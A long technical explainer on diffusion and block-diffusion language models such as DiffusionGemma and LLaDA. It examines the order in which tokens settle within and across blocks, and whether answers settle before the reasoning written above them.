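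With a text of 1,024 tokens, the order remains open for these shares of pairs:

| Block length | All pairs | Neighbours | 20 tokens apart | 100 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 32 | 3% | 97% | 38% | 0% |
| 256 | 25% | 99.7% | 94% | 68% |

At DiffusionGemma's block length, a reader can infer almost nothing from the block boundaries about the order of steps within a paragraph, but much more about the order of paragraphs. The model may still tend to work from left to right inside a canvas, but the boundaries don't guarantee it.

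To use any of this, a reader has to find the block boundaries. Decoders place them by counting tokens, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence, and the end of the reasoning can share a block with the answer. In some models, their position in the response also depends on the prompt's length. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) notes that in LLaDA 2.1, which typically uses blocks of 32 tokens, a block can overlap with the prompt, and the prompt tokens in that block stay frozen. After a prompt of 50 tokens, the first 14 tokens of the response complete a block that began in the prompt. A reader who has the response but not the full prompt, including any hidden system instructions, would therefore misplace the boundaries.

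Even where the order is certain, it doesn't show which earlier token led to which later one. "So drive slowly" comes after "Ice ahead", but the model might have given the same advice after any hazard, or simply because the prompt asked for a speed warning. To find out, a researcher could change "Ice" to "Deer" in the finished first block and have the model write the second block many times from each version. This is a fair test in BD3-LM and DiffusionGemma, since the model would start the second block from the finished text and nothing else. The test doesn't work within a finished canvas, because the second half was not generated from the finished first half.

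### Editing inside a block

Some decoders revise tokens they have already drafted, but only within the block they are still decoding. In *BlockGen*, Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2026) train one network on several block sizes, including blocks of a single token, so that it can also work as an autoregressive model. Their hybrid sampler drafts a whole block by diffusion, then uses the network in autoregressive mode to score each token by its probability given the tokens before it. The sampler replaces the lowest-scoring tokens with noise and continues denoising. For example, at a stage where a quarter of a sixteen-token block should still be noise, it would overwrite the four lowest-scoring tokens.

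All of this happens in the current block, so the order between blocks is as reliable as in BD3-LM. Within the block, the method could mislead a reader, because the sampler favours drafts that look natural to a left-to-right model but doesn't write them from left to right. The finished block may read more like a sequence of steps than an ordinary diffusion block does, even though it is no more likely to have been written as one.

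LLaDA 2.1 also revises its text. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) added token editing in *LLaDA2.1* to speed up generation. According to *Beyond Block Boundaries* (2026), at each step the sampler fills any mask where the network's confidence in its prediction is above one threshold. It also replaces an existing token if the network now predicts a different one with confidence above a second threshold. When no masks are left, the model runs up to sixteen more passes that only edit, stopping early if a pass changes nothing, and the block then becomes permanent.

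With token editing, a token can therefore still change while its block is being decoded, but not after the block is finished. LLaDA 2.1 also uses block-causal attention and caches its finished blocks. In these respects it is more like BD3-LM than like the original LLaDA.

### Working on several blocks at once

The guarantee is harder to state for decoders that overlap blocks. *Multi-Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) replaces the single current block with a "running-set" of consecutive blocks that the model decodes together. The set can include finished blocks that are waiting to enter the cache. Everything before the set is committed and can't change. When the set contains only one block, the method is the same as ordinary block diffusion.

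When a decoder works on several blocks at once, a reader can rely only on the boundary at the edge of the running-set, the group of blocks in progress. Suppose a decoder always works on two blocks, first on blocks 1 and 2, then on 2 and 3, and so on. Tokens in neighbouring blocks may then have formed at the same time, so their order is unknown, as it already is within a block. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the share of token pairs whose order is unknown rises from 3% when decoding one block at a time to 9% with blocks of 32 tokens, and from 25% to 62% with blocks of 256.

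*One Block Ahead* (2026) applies this kind of overlap to DiffusionGemma, so that each pass covers 512 positions instead of 256. It examines, among other design choices, how attention should run between the two canvases, which determines what a reader can conclude from the record. If the current canvas can attend to the next one, words in the next canvas can influence words before them. The B3 method prevents this by letting attention run only backwards, so the current canvas develops as it would have alone. The reader can then still conclude that the next canvas had no influence on the current one, even though the model drafted some of their words at the same time.

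The record is less complete either way, as it is with B3, because the first drafts of the next canvas can respond to words that later disappear. Suppose the first canvas contains "Fog" when the model starts on the second, and the model then changes it to "Ice". By then, the second canvas may already contain advice about headlights. Unless the sampler corrects the mismatch, the finished text will connect ice with headlights without explaining why. Any tokens or self-conditioning vectors that a decoder keeps when the second canvas becomes the current one can carry over the influence of deleted words. The equation for the next block then no longer holds, because the block also depends on information from the drafts that is missing from the finished text.

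*From Bits to Rounds* (2025) loosens the order in another way. Its decoder, ETE, gives each block a fixed number of steps and then opens the next one, even if masks remain. It can fill those masks later, alongside the newer block, which the paper presents as an advantage because later positions can "inform and confirm earlier predictions". The decoder can keep every accepted token final and still lose the order between blocks. For example, "Ice" could be one of the last words it fills, well after "drive slowly", even though "Ice" is in an earlier block.

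### Correcting earlier blocks

Two methods go further and change earlier blocks using later text. *Beyond Block Boundaries* proposes one of them, Multi-Block Editing. It keeps LLaDA 2.1's rule for replacing tokens but drops the extra editing passes at the end of each block, and instead refines the block after later blocks have supplied more context. That makes sense for quality, since some errors only become apparent later. But a reader can no longer assume that a premise in one block had its present wording when the model wrote the conclusion in the next.

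Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) designed the other method, ProSeCo (short for "progressive self-correction"), in *Learn from Your Mistakes* to let masked models revise accepted tokens. During training, the network fills in a masked text, then takes its own completed version as input and learns to restore the original. This second step is essential because a model with ordinary training never learns to change a token that is already in place. When the researchers applied the same correction procedure to such a model, it failed to fix errors.

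In the version of ProSeCo that works in blocks, a round of correction has four steps:

1. The network predicts every position in the answer, including those in blocks that the sampler has not yet reached.
2. The sampler builds a complete provisional answer from the most likely tokens.
3. The network reads this provisional answer and revises it, once or several times.
4. The sampler copies the revisions to all positions that already held a token, in the current block and in every earlier one. Positions that were masked stay masked.

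As a result, the network can rewrite the first block with a draft of the last block in its input. If the draft's conclusion doesn't follow, the network might adjust a premise to fit it. The sampler then discards the unwritten part of the draft, and the final conclusion may differ. A finished premise can therefore depend on a conclusion that doesn't appear anywhere in the text. ProSeCo loses order and finality across the whole answer, and completeness too. A reader can tell from its blocks only where the sampler was filling masks at a given time.

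The corrections improve results. Schiff and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA base model with their method and tested it with and without correction during sampling. At the most thorough setting, correction raised accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3% on the programming test MBPP, from 52.0% to 55.1% on MATH, and from 91.4% to 92.2% on GSM8K. These gains come from corrections to both the current block and earlier ones, so a developer who froze finished blocks would lose at most this much.

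Developers have a reason to freeze finished blocks anyway, because doing so speeds up decoding. When a decoder changes a token in the first block, the stored results for that token and every later token that attended to it become outdated. ProSeCo's published procedure for blocks avoids this problem by running without a cache, but it must then process the full text on every pass. Schiff and colleagues say the procedure would be easy to adapt to caching. However, a decoder that reuses stored results without refreshing them cannot account for changes to the text they were computed from.

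### Sets of tokens instead of blocks

*Set Diffusion* (Arriola and Kuleshov, 2026) removes the fixed block but keeps most of the record. The model generates text in sets of tokens that need not be adjacent. At each step, the network predicts tokens for several open positions and the sampler accepts some of them. The accepted tokens go into the cache immediately and never change after that.

A schedule keeps the process moving roughly from left to right. It gives each position an interval in which the sampler must fill it, and the interval starts later for positions further to the right. If the intervals of two positions don't overlap, the sampler always fills the left one first, but it can fill nearby positions in either order. The main experiments use windows of at most 8, 16 or 32 positions. With a window of 32, the sampler can fill any two positions less than 32 apart in either order,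 which applies to about 6% of the pairs in a text of 1,024 tokens.

Each token attends only to its own set and the sets before it, so the stored results depend on the order of generation. For example, the results for "Ice" are different if "slowly" was already there. A reader who has only the finished text can't recompute them, but the missing information is small. A list of the step at which the sampler accepted each token should be enough to reconstruct the run, since there are no discarded drafts or self-conditioning vectors to save. Reconstructing a DiffusionGemma run would require a copy of every canvas and its vectors.

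The flexible order also helped performance. On GSM8K, the model with a window of 8 solved 66.4% of problems, while the BD3-LM that Arriola and Kuleshov match it to, which uses blocks of four, solved 63.5%. The first model was also slightly faster. An autoregressive model in the same comparison solved 75.7%.

The token-pair count roughly compares these designs, again for 1,024 tokens. The overlapping decoders are counted with attention in both directions, the worst case for order.

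| Design | Pairs whose order is open | Can accepted text change after later text appears? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 2.1, standard decoding, blocks of 32 | 3% | only within the current block |
| Set diffusion, window of 32 | 6% | no |
| Two blocks of 32 at a time | 9% | only in blocks still in progress |
| DiffusionGemma, standard decoding | 25% | only within the current canvas |
| Two canvases of 256 at a time | 62% | only in canvases still in progress |
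| ProSeCo | 100% | yes, anywhere in the answer |

The same model can run with different decoders, so its name alone doesn't determine where a text belongs in this table. Google DeepMind recommends its own sampler for DiffusionGemma but notes that the model can run with others, and B3 already uses a different one with the released weights. A reader can't tell from a finished text which decoder produced it, so users of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to tell them the block length and whether the decoder changed finished blocks.

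## In what order do tokens settle inside a block?

Researchers have to observe the sampler as it runs to learn the order in which tokens settle within a DiffusionGemma canvas, because block boundaries don't show it. Most who have done so found that tokens tend to settle from left to right, but not consistently enough for a reader to tell which of two particular words settled first.

### Recording the acceptances

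Asaria and colleagues attached a hook, which is code that records what a function does without changing it, to the function DiffusionGemma's sampler uses to accept tokens. For each position on the canvas, the hook recorded the first call that accepted a token there and the entropy at that moment. The entropy predicted correct answers in maths but not on factual questions.

The 600 runs covered six kinds of task: GSM8K maths problems, code completion from HumanEval, code written from a description (MBPP), short factual questions, open-ended instructions, and JSON output. Each kind had 20 prompts, and each prompt was run with five random seeds.

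They summarised the order with Kendall's $\tau_b$, a rank correlation between a token's position and the call that first accepted it. A value of 1 means strict left-to-right order, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means tokens tend to settle from right to left.

Take the four tokens of "Ice ahead, slow". Suppose the sampler accepts "ahead" in the first call, "Ice" and the comma in the second, and "slow" in the third. Four tokens form six pairs. The sampler accepted four of these pairs in left-to-right order and one, "Ice" and "ahead", in reverse. "Ice" and the comma tie. With $C$ pairs in order, $D$ in reverse, $T$ ties and $n$ pairs altogether,

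$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{n\,(n-T)}} = \frac{4-1}{\sqrt{6\cdot 5}} \approx 0.55$$

Ties between tokens accepted in the same call lower $\tau_b$ even when no pair is in reverse order. If the first call had accepted "Ice" and "ahead", the second had accepted the comma, and the third had accepted "slow", $\tau_b$ would be 0.91, even though every pair accepted in different calls would be in order.

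### A partial left-to-right order

The results for the six tasks were as follows. The last column is arithmetic from the published averages and leaves out ties.

| Task | $\tau_b$ | Tokens accepted per call | Pairs accepted in the same call | Other pairs in left-to-right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% | 80% |
| Code completion | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% | 80% |
| Code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% | 84% |
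| Factual questions | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% | 83% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% | 77% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% | 46% |

In every task but JSON, the model clearly tends to settle tokens from left to right, though not in anything close to strict order. Asaria and colleagues call the bias moderate. Ties explain part of the gap between $\tau_b$ and 1, because the highest value $\tau_b$ can reach is the square root of the share of pairs that don't tie. In code completion, where half the pairs tie, that maximum is 0.71. Dividing each $\tau_b$ by its maximum gives the share of untied pairs that settled left to right minus the share that settled in reverse. By this measure, code completion is as close to left-to-right order as maths.

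The calculation is approximate, since it combines averages over many runs. It does reproduce the out-of-order rates that Asaria and colleagues report, which range from 8.6% to 20.8% of all pairs. (They write that these rates include ties. They can't, because at least 11% of pairs tie in every task.)

In a maths answer, about 58% of token pairs settle in reading order, 28% in the same call and 14% in reverse order. A reader who assumes that the earlier of two words settled first will therefore be right more often than not.

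Tokens in JSON output settle in practically no order. One plausible reason is that the format determines much of the text in advance. If the prompt asks for a name and an age, the model can place the braces, the labels and perhaps both values in the same call, since it doesn't need to know the age to choose the name.

### Groups of sixteen

An earlier run with only two seeds had led Asaria and colleagues to a stronger claim, that DiffusionGemma writes in small groups of 16 tokens from left to right. They withdrew it after the larger run. To test it, they had grouped neighbouring tokens into bins, counted each bin as accepted when its first token was, and calculated $\tau_b$ for the bins. If the model really worked in groups of 16, the value should have jumped at that size. For maths it rose smoothly instead:

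| Bin size in tokens | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_b$ between bins | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Decoding looks more orderly with larger bins partly because the order of tokens within each bin is not counted. The value of 0.91 also comes from very few comparisons, since a typical maths answer in this test was probably about 190 tokens long, which makes three bins of 64 and only three pairs.

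The study's control also uses the number 16. It is an artificial order in which each group of 16 tokens forms at once and the groups follow one another from left to right. The analysts chose that group size, and it isn't a feature of DiffusionGemma, whose block has 256 tokens. The control scores between 0.94 and 0.96 on maths, both kinds of code and open-ended instructions, far above the real model. On short factual answers it scores only 0.41, below the real model's 0.46. Those answers average around 19 tokens, so nearly the whole answer falls into one group and the control consists mostly of ties, which means it can't serve as a benchmark for order there.

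Asaria and colleagues treat the gap between the control and the model as a measure of disorder within groups of 16 tokens. In open-ended answers, about 21% of pairs settle in reverse order, but only about 15% of all pairs in a text of that length are fewer than 16 tokens apart. Some of the reversed pairs must therefore be at least 16 tokens apart. At that distance, a conclusion could settle before the clause that gives its reason.

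None of this conflicts with the strict order between blocks, because the hook recorded only what happened while a canvas was open.

### First acceptance and settling

The hook recorded when the sampler first accepted each position, which may be earlier than when the position settled. Over the 600 runs, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 withdrawals of accepted positions. Only 220 runs had none. The average was 7.5 per run and the median was 2, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the withdrawals.

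Withdrawals could have distorted the measured order, so the researchers recalculated $\tau_b$ using only the 220 runs without withdrawals. It rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for maths, fell from 0.43 to 0.39 for code completion, and hardly changed for factual questions and JSON. Withdrawals therefore do not explain the overall lean.

*RES* found that at DiffusionGemma's standard entropy limit, 97 to 99% of accepted positions never change to a different token. There can still be thousands of withdrawals, because a position can lose its token and later get the same one back. First acceptance is therefore a fair proxy for settling at the standard limit, but a poor one at looser limits. When the researchers relaxed the limit and froze every token on first acceptance, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 73% to 20%. With the relaxed limit but no freezing, accuracy stayed near 70%, so the model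 was relying on later revisions.

The same paper also tracked settling directly by measuring the unbroken run of converged tokens from the left edge of the canvas, counting a position as converged once it held its final token. By the twentieth denoising step, this run covered more than half the canvas on average on all three benchmarks. Most canvases finish before the twentieth step, so this average probably describes the slower ones. The paper calls the left-to-right bias strong, while Asaria and colleagues call it partial. But the paper used different tasks (graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems), and a ratio of four ordered pairs to one reversed pair could fit either word.

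### Length first, and code from the skeleton

Asaria and colleagues excluded from all these figures the end-of-text tokens that fill the rest of the canvas after a short answer. The sampler accepts those tokens first, so including them brings $\tau_b$ to about −0.9, as if the model wrote almost entirely backwards.

The exclusion makes sense for a study of how the words form, but the early padding also roughly sets the length of the text. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one denoising step, the model gave padding a probability of nearly 100% at every position beyond 55, while the wording was still uncertain. The finished answer had 50 tokens.

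They turned this into an estimate of length. If $p_i$ is the probability that position $i$ holds padding, the expected length of the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i (1-p_i)$$

If six positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the expected length is 3.5 tokens. Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences in the photosynthesis prompt and compared the expected length with the length of the final answer. The two were close after the first step and almost equal two steps later.

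DiffusionGemma can place the end of its answer before it writes the middle, then fit its explanation into the space that remains. An autoregressive model may also plan for a certain length, but it has to write the middle first. A reader who sees DiffusionGemma's argument stop after two reasons can't tell whether the model had no third reason or had already filled that part of the canvas with padding. The early estimate doesn't prove that length shaped the content, though, because the first pass may also contain a rough plan of what to write.

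Code can also form out of order. When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function that finds a particular stretch of a list, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code. It wrote the main loop next, then the comments and the variables the loop uses, which appear above the loop in the finished program. They saw this "skeleton-first" pattern with many code prompts.

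A programmer reading the result from top to bottom sees the variables before the loop that uses them, although the model wrote the loop first and then filled in variables to fit it. This hardly matters if the function is correct, but a comment that seems to announce a plan may describe code that already existed.

In the acceptance records, code written from a description has the highest $\tau_b$ of all six tasks, so the pattern doesn't make code less orderly than prose overall. Both findings can hold if the model departs from left-to-right order at a few structural points and otherwise follows it. Engels and colleagues present their examples as case studies and list how often such behaviour occurs as an open question.

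The order also depends on the logic of the task. DiffusionGemma tends to settle tokens in the logical order of the steps, and also from left to right. This pattern appears across three kinds of task: science questions, which usually need one inference after another; poems, which mainly have to be coherent as a whole; and prompts that tell the model to write out a chain of reasoning backwards. In the backwards task the two tendencies conflict, because the first logical step comes last in the text.

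### Does the lean come from autoregressive training?

DiffusionGemma's lean could simply be a habit left over from its autoregressive training. LLaDA makes a useful comparison, because it had no such training.

Hou and Kwok (2026), in *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models*, compared LLaDA with SDAR, a block diffusion model of the same size adapted from an autoregressive one. Both models wrote HumanEval programs in blocks of 32 tokens. At each step, the sampler filled the one position where the model's confidence was highest, so no two positions were filled at the same step. In strict left-to-right order, the sampler would fill position 1 at step 1, position 2 at step 2, and so on.

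| | Random order | LLaDA | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that fill exactly the left-to-right position | 3% | 27% | 39% |
| Steps that fill a position at most two places away | 15% | 70% | 75% |

(The values for random order are calculated.) LLaDA's tendency to settle tokens from left to right is nearly as strong as SDAR's if small departures from that order are allowed, so a model can acquire this tendency without any autoregressive training. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) also describes LLaDA as writing almost from left to right, with local reversals of one or two tokens.

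Measures of order differ in how heavily they penalise departures from left-to-right order. A common measure is global ARness. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) uses its strictest form, the share of steps that fill the leftmost remaining mask. If a sampler skips the first of 32 positions, fills the other 31 in order and then returns to the first, this share is 3%, while $\tau_b$ is 0.88. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

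*Lost in Diffusion* attributes LLaDA's order mainly to its confidence rule, which picks the token that is easiest to predict. That is usually the one right after the existing text. Measurements by Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SETCOMMIT*, fit this explanation. On GSM8K problems, the positions a confidence rule selected together tended to be close neighbours. Revealing one token changed the probability of a predicted token right next to it by 0.115 on average, but changed the probability of one 32 places away by only 0.035. When a new block starts, all the finished text is on its left, so confidence should tend to spread from that side.

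The order can change with the sampler's settings. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that the treatment of end-of-text tokens can alter the order in which a sampler accepts positions. Confidence patterns also differ between models. *MDPO* (2025) found that on maths problems LLaDA is more confident about masked tokens at both ends of the text, whereas Dream is more confident about those near the beginning. Dream is a masked model without trained blocks that started from the autoregressive Qwen2.5.

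Dream should help to separate the two possible causes, since it started from an autoregressive model but doesn't use blocks, though the evidence is mixed. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) found that Dream's internal representations still closely resemble those of Qwen2.5, including a strong bias towards recent tokens that LLaDA mostly lacks. Yet *Lost in Diffusion* describes Dream's decoding as more flexible and less sequential than LLaDA's. Dream and LLaDA use different decoding rules, which may outweigh the effect of their training.

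### Order as a tendency and order as a rule

The effect of training is clearer when the sampler must follow a fixed order. Hou and Kwok forced both models to fill the leftmost mask at every step. On HumanEval, SDAR scored at least 1.9 percentage points higher this way than with any of the three flexible rules they tried. LLaDA scored lower than with any of those rules, and 4.2 points below the best of them. So although LLaDA tends to fill masks from left to right under flexible rules, it still benefits from filling some out of order.

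Hou and Kwok offer two explanations for SDAR's result. Adaptation is brief compared with the original training, and may not erase what the model learned from it. One similar model, Fast-dLLM v2, had a billion tokens of diffusion training on top of the 18 trillion with which Qwen2.5 was trained. The other explanation is that block training shows a model more inputs of the kind it meets in left-to-right writing, where everything before a certain point is visible and everything after it is masked. For $L$ tokens and a masking probability $t$ drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that exactly the first $k$ tokens stay visible is

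$$\int_0^1 (1-t)^k\, t^{L-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{(L+1)\binom{L}{k}}$$

If the tokens in a block of 32 settle in a uniformly random order, the chance that a token settles when all the tokens before it have settled, and none after it have, is 3% for the first token and 0.1% for the second. For a token halfway through a 1,024-token text decoded without blocks, the chance is about $10^{-310}$.

The second explanation works better for the start of a block than for its middle, where the chance is still below one in ten billion. Hou and Kwok also calculate how closely the average training input matches the left-to-right pattern. The match rises from 50% in the first block to 95% in the tenth, but only because of the finished blocks to the left. Within the current block it is 50%, the same as for LLaDA. Since SDAR has both the autoregressive start and the block training, the comparison can't show how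 much each contributes. Separating the two would require comparing two block diffusion models with the same sampler, one trained from scratch and one adapted from an autoregressive model.

A developer can turn the tendency to settle from left to right into a rule. Hou and Kwok's sampler, PARD, goes through the masked positions from left to right and accepts tokens until it reaches one below a confidence threshold. If the first token is below the threshold, PARD accepts only that token. On SDAR, PARD matched the 73.6% average accuracy of strict one-at-a-time decoding and ran 1.5 to 3.1 times as fast. The usual parallel sampler, which accepts confident tokens anywhere in the block, averaged 70.2%.

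If a model uses PARD and never revises accepted tokens, no word can form before a word to its left, even inside a block. The reader would then lose only the order of tokens accepted in the same step. LLaDA 2.1 also performed well with PARD, but it can edit tokens, so an early word in the current block may still change to fit a later one.

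## Can the answer settle before the reasoning written ahead of it?

A diffusion model can settle the answer to a maths problem before it fills in the reasoning written above it, if both are in the same block. Readers can therefore be wrong to assume that the reasoning shows how the model reached the answer. Diffusion models seem to settle the answer first mostly on easy problems, but readers can't tell from the finished text when this has happened.

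*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model has to work out the total. About halfway through decoding, the text already ended with "The answer is 3", while the positions for the white fibre were still masks. The model filled in "2 / 2 = 1" later. That calculation is correct, and the network presumably did an equivalent one in its layers to reach 3. But the answer can't have depended on the written line, which didn't exist yet.

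### How early LLaDA has the answer

Li and colleagues looked for the first step at which LLaDA's most likely tokens matched the correct answer, including tokens the sampler had not yet accepted. They ran the model on GSM8K with 256 positions and counted only the problems it eventually got right. In some runs they placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the empty text to mark where the answer should go.

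| Sampler | "Answer:" in place from the start? | Correct answer predicted by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 32, most confident tokens first | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Blocks of 32, most confident tokens first | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| One block of 256, random order | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |

Li and colleagues call this early answer convergence. The figures in their abstract, up to 97% for GSM8K and 99% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, come from runs without block boundaries. With blocks of 32 tokens and no added word, LLaDA had the answer by the halfway point on fewer than a quarter of the problems it solved.

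The figure for random order is also inflated because it leaves out wrong answers. An accepted token never changes in this kind of model, and a random sampler accepts a one-token answer in the first half of the run about half the time. If that token is wrong, the problem is excluded, so up to half of the remaining problems would pass the 50% mark automatically. The effect is still large, since the other half would need a rate of about 94% for the total to reach 97.2%.

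The 24.2% figure may also be too high for a different reason. Halfway through a run with blocks of 32, the model has finished four blocks, or 128 tokens. By then, it may have written all the reasoning for a short solution, followed by the answer. Li and colleagues don't separate these cases from those where the answer settled before the reasoning was written.

The runs with "Answer:" in place are stronger evidence of an early answer. Although LLaDA has written only 64 tokens after a quarter of the steps, it already predicts the right answer at the end of the response on most of the problems it solves. The answer has not settled, because it belongs to a later block, but the model clearly favours it.

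On problems that LLaDA got wrong, the predicted answer usually changed for the last time in the final 20% of the steps. An answer that stays the same from early on is therefore more likely to be right.

Li and colleagues use this in a sampler called Prophet, which stops once the answer looks stable. At each step, Prophet averages the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens across the answer positions. When the average exceeds a threshold, Prophet fills all the remaining masks in one step. The threshold falls during the run, from 8 to 5 to 3.5 on GSM8K, so stopping earlier requires a larger gap.

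On GSM8K, LLaDA with Prophet took about 160 steps instead of 256 and scored 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for full decoding. The last step therefore filled in about 96 tokens, some of them probably padding. The network predicts each of these tokens separately from the same input, so any reasoning among them can't have influenced the answer. Prophet also made Dream 1.71 times as fast on GSM8K, with 75.2% accuracy compared with 75.3% for full decoding.

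Prophet did less well in a later paper, *Just on Time* (2026), where it scored below full decoding in all eight comparisons, four with LLaDA and four with Dream, by 0.9 to 12.5 percentage points. This suggests that the later steps improve the answer on some tasks, so the early prediction is not always the final answer.

### Asking for the answer first

An autoregressive model does badly when it has to state its answer before its reasoning, because it must choose the answer before writing any of the working. A diffusion model can leave the answer's position unfilled and come back to it. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Thinking Out of Order*.

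ReasonOrderQA is a benchmark of 1,000 problems. Each problem contains a passage of about 1,000 tokens, mostly filler, with three or four numbers hidden in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula. The four difficulty levels, D1 to D4, range from adding three small numbers to a nested calculation with four larger ones. The response has separate parts for the retrieved numbers, the reasoning and the answer, so the researchers who built the benchmark could track when each part formed.

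They compared LLaDA with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, and ran LLaDA with several samplers:

| Model and sampler | Accuracy, reasoning first | Accuracy, answer first | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, autoregressive | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |
| LLaDA, most confident tokens first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, strictly left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |

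Qwen is much the better model when it can reason first, and much the worse when it can't. (Yu and colleagues put the relative loss for diffusion models at no more than 14% in their abstract and no more than 4% in their conclusion. LLaDA's standard sampler, the second row here, loses 17%.)

Yu and colleagues report that the gap between the two layouts on GSM8K is 2% for LLaDA, 46% for Dream and 67% for Qwen. They attribute Dream's result to its autoregressive origins. That explanation would fit *MDPO*, since a model with more confidence in early positions would soon settle an answer at the top of the text. It fits less well with the flexible decoding that *Lost in Diffusion* describes.

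Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's stability to its lower confidence in harder answers. Its average confidence in the answer fell from about 0.99 at D1 to 0.55 at D4, so the sampler leaves hard answers undecided while the reasoning forms, even though they come first in the text. The timings below are for a 256-token text with the answer at the top and one token accepted per step. The last column gives the step at which the list of hidden numbers in the model's predictions was nearly complete and correct.

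| Level | Formula | Approximate accuracy | Answer complete at step | List of numbers nearly right at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 99% | 10 | 87 |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 55% | 13 | 49 |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 35% | 63 | 63 |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 1% | 203 | 20 |

At D1, the model completed the sum long before the list of numbers that went into it. It must have located those numbers in the passage, or it could not have added them correctly 99% of the time. It didn't need to write them down first, and the answer didn't come from the written list, though the list is true and relevant.

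The answer settled latest at D4, where LLaDA solved only one of the 109 problems. At D3, correct answers were complete after about 30 steps on average, earlier than wrong ones. A late answer may mean only that the model was unsure, so it doesn't prove that the model was making good use of its reasoning.

The changes in the predicted answer during the run are better evidence for that. At D3, its accuracy rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end, and part of the rise came after the model had found the numbers. At D2, accuracy had already levelled off by step 20. Yu and colleagues think the D2 answers were too similar in difficulty to the rest of the text for the sampler to delay them. The delay also helped less in longer texts. With 64 positions instead of 256, the list of numbers was nearly right within 4 to 11 steps at every level, and accuracy kept rising after that.

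The random sampler ignores confidence, yet it lost fewer points than the standard sampler when the answer had to come first. This is a problem for the explanation based on confidence. Using confidence does improve accuracy in both layouts, but not being forced to fill in the answer at the start may be enough for a sampler to cope with the reversed layout.

Yu and colleagues set the block length to 256, the length of the whole text, so their runs were not block-wise and their results describe what can happen inside a single block. With blocks of 32, LLaDA would have to complete an answer at the top of the text by step 32, and the averages of 63 and 203 steps at D3 and D4 would be impossible. It would lose much of its advantage over Qwen in this layout. With the reasoning first, LLaDA would have to finish the early reasoning before it could settle an answer in a later block. Yu and colleagues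 suggest block-wise generation as a possible remedy for the trouble with long texts, but they didn't test it.

### Counting squares

Unlike LLaDA, DiffusionGemma can revise an answer that is already on the canvas. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. The correct answer is eight, since the squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784.

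At step 3, the model's predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and its leading two-digit candidate was 12. By step 4 its leading answer, with moderate confidence, was 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Over the next three steps, it computed the square roots of the two limits further down the canvas, then changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

The reasoning corrected the answer, even though it comes after the "8" in the text. An autoregressive model could not have produced the text this way. A reader who sees "8" followed by an explanation would naturally, but wrongly, suspect that the model guessed and then justified its guess.

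Engels and colleagues also saw cases in which an early answer and the words around it "locked in" before the reasoning was ready, and the model then had trouble changing them. This often happened when the correction would have changed the number of tokens, as in going from 12 to 8, because everything after the answer would have had to shift by one position. But it also happened when the correction would have fitted in the same space. They suggest that the model can correct itself only while its predictions for the answer remain uncertain enough.

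Li and colleagues found that wrong answers keep changing until late in the run. This seems to conflict with lock-in, but the two results come from different models, and Li and colleagues describe a general pattern on GSM8K, while Engels and colleagues report individual cases. Early stability can make a correct answer more likely without guaranteeing it. When a wrong answer locks in, the reasoning may contradict it, which a careful reader would notice. The reasoning may also adapt to the wrong answer, which is more worrying because the text would then look consistent.

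### Damaging the reasoning

Timing shows only whether the reasoning came early enough to influence the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, researchers held DiffusionGemma's own reasoning in place on the canvas at every denoising step, replaced a fraction of its tokens with random ones, and measured how often the answer changed. They compared these runs with runs in which they held the reasoning in place but left it intact.

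The problems belonged to four families:

- trick questions with a tempting wrong answer
- counting and listing
- hard arithmetic and listing
- chains in which the model computes a value and then transforms it in several steps

Three language models rated the difficulty of each problem after seeing only the question and the correct answer. The researchers also recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing, and took the median over five random seeds.

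On harder problems, damage to the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer settled later. Token entropy, measured in one run per problem, followed the same pattern. Where damage rarely changed the answer, the answer's entropy fell before the reasoning's, but where damage often changed it, the answer's entropy stayed high until the reasoning had settled.

The test suits DiffusionGemma well because the model was trained to remove random tokens, so a damaged line looks much like one that hasn't formed yet. A model that had never seen random tokens might fail just because its input looked strange. But the noise normally clears from one step to the next, and in this test it stayed, so some answers may have changed because the model couldn't repair the text around them.

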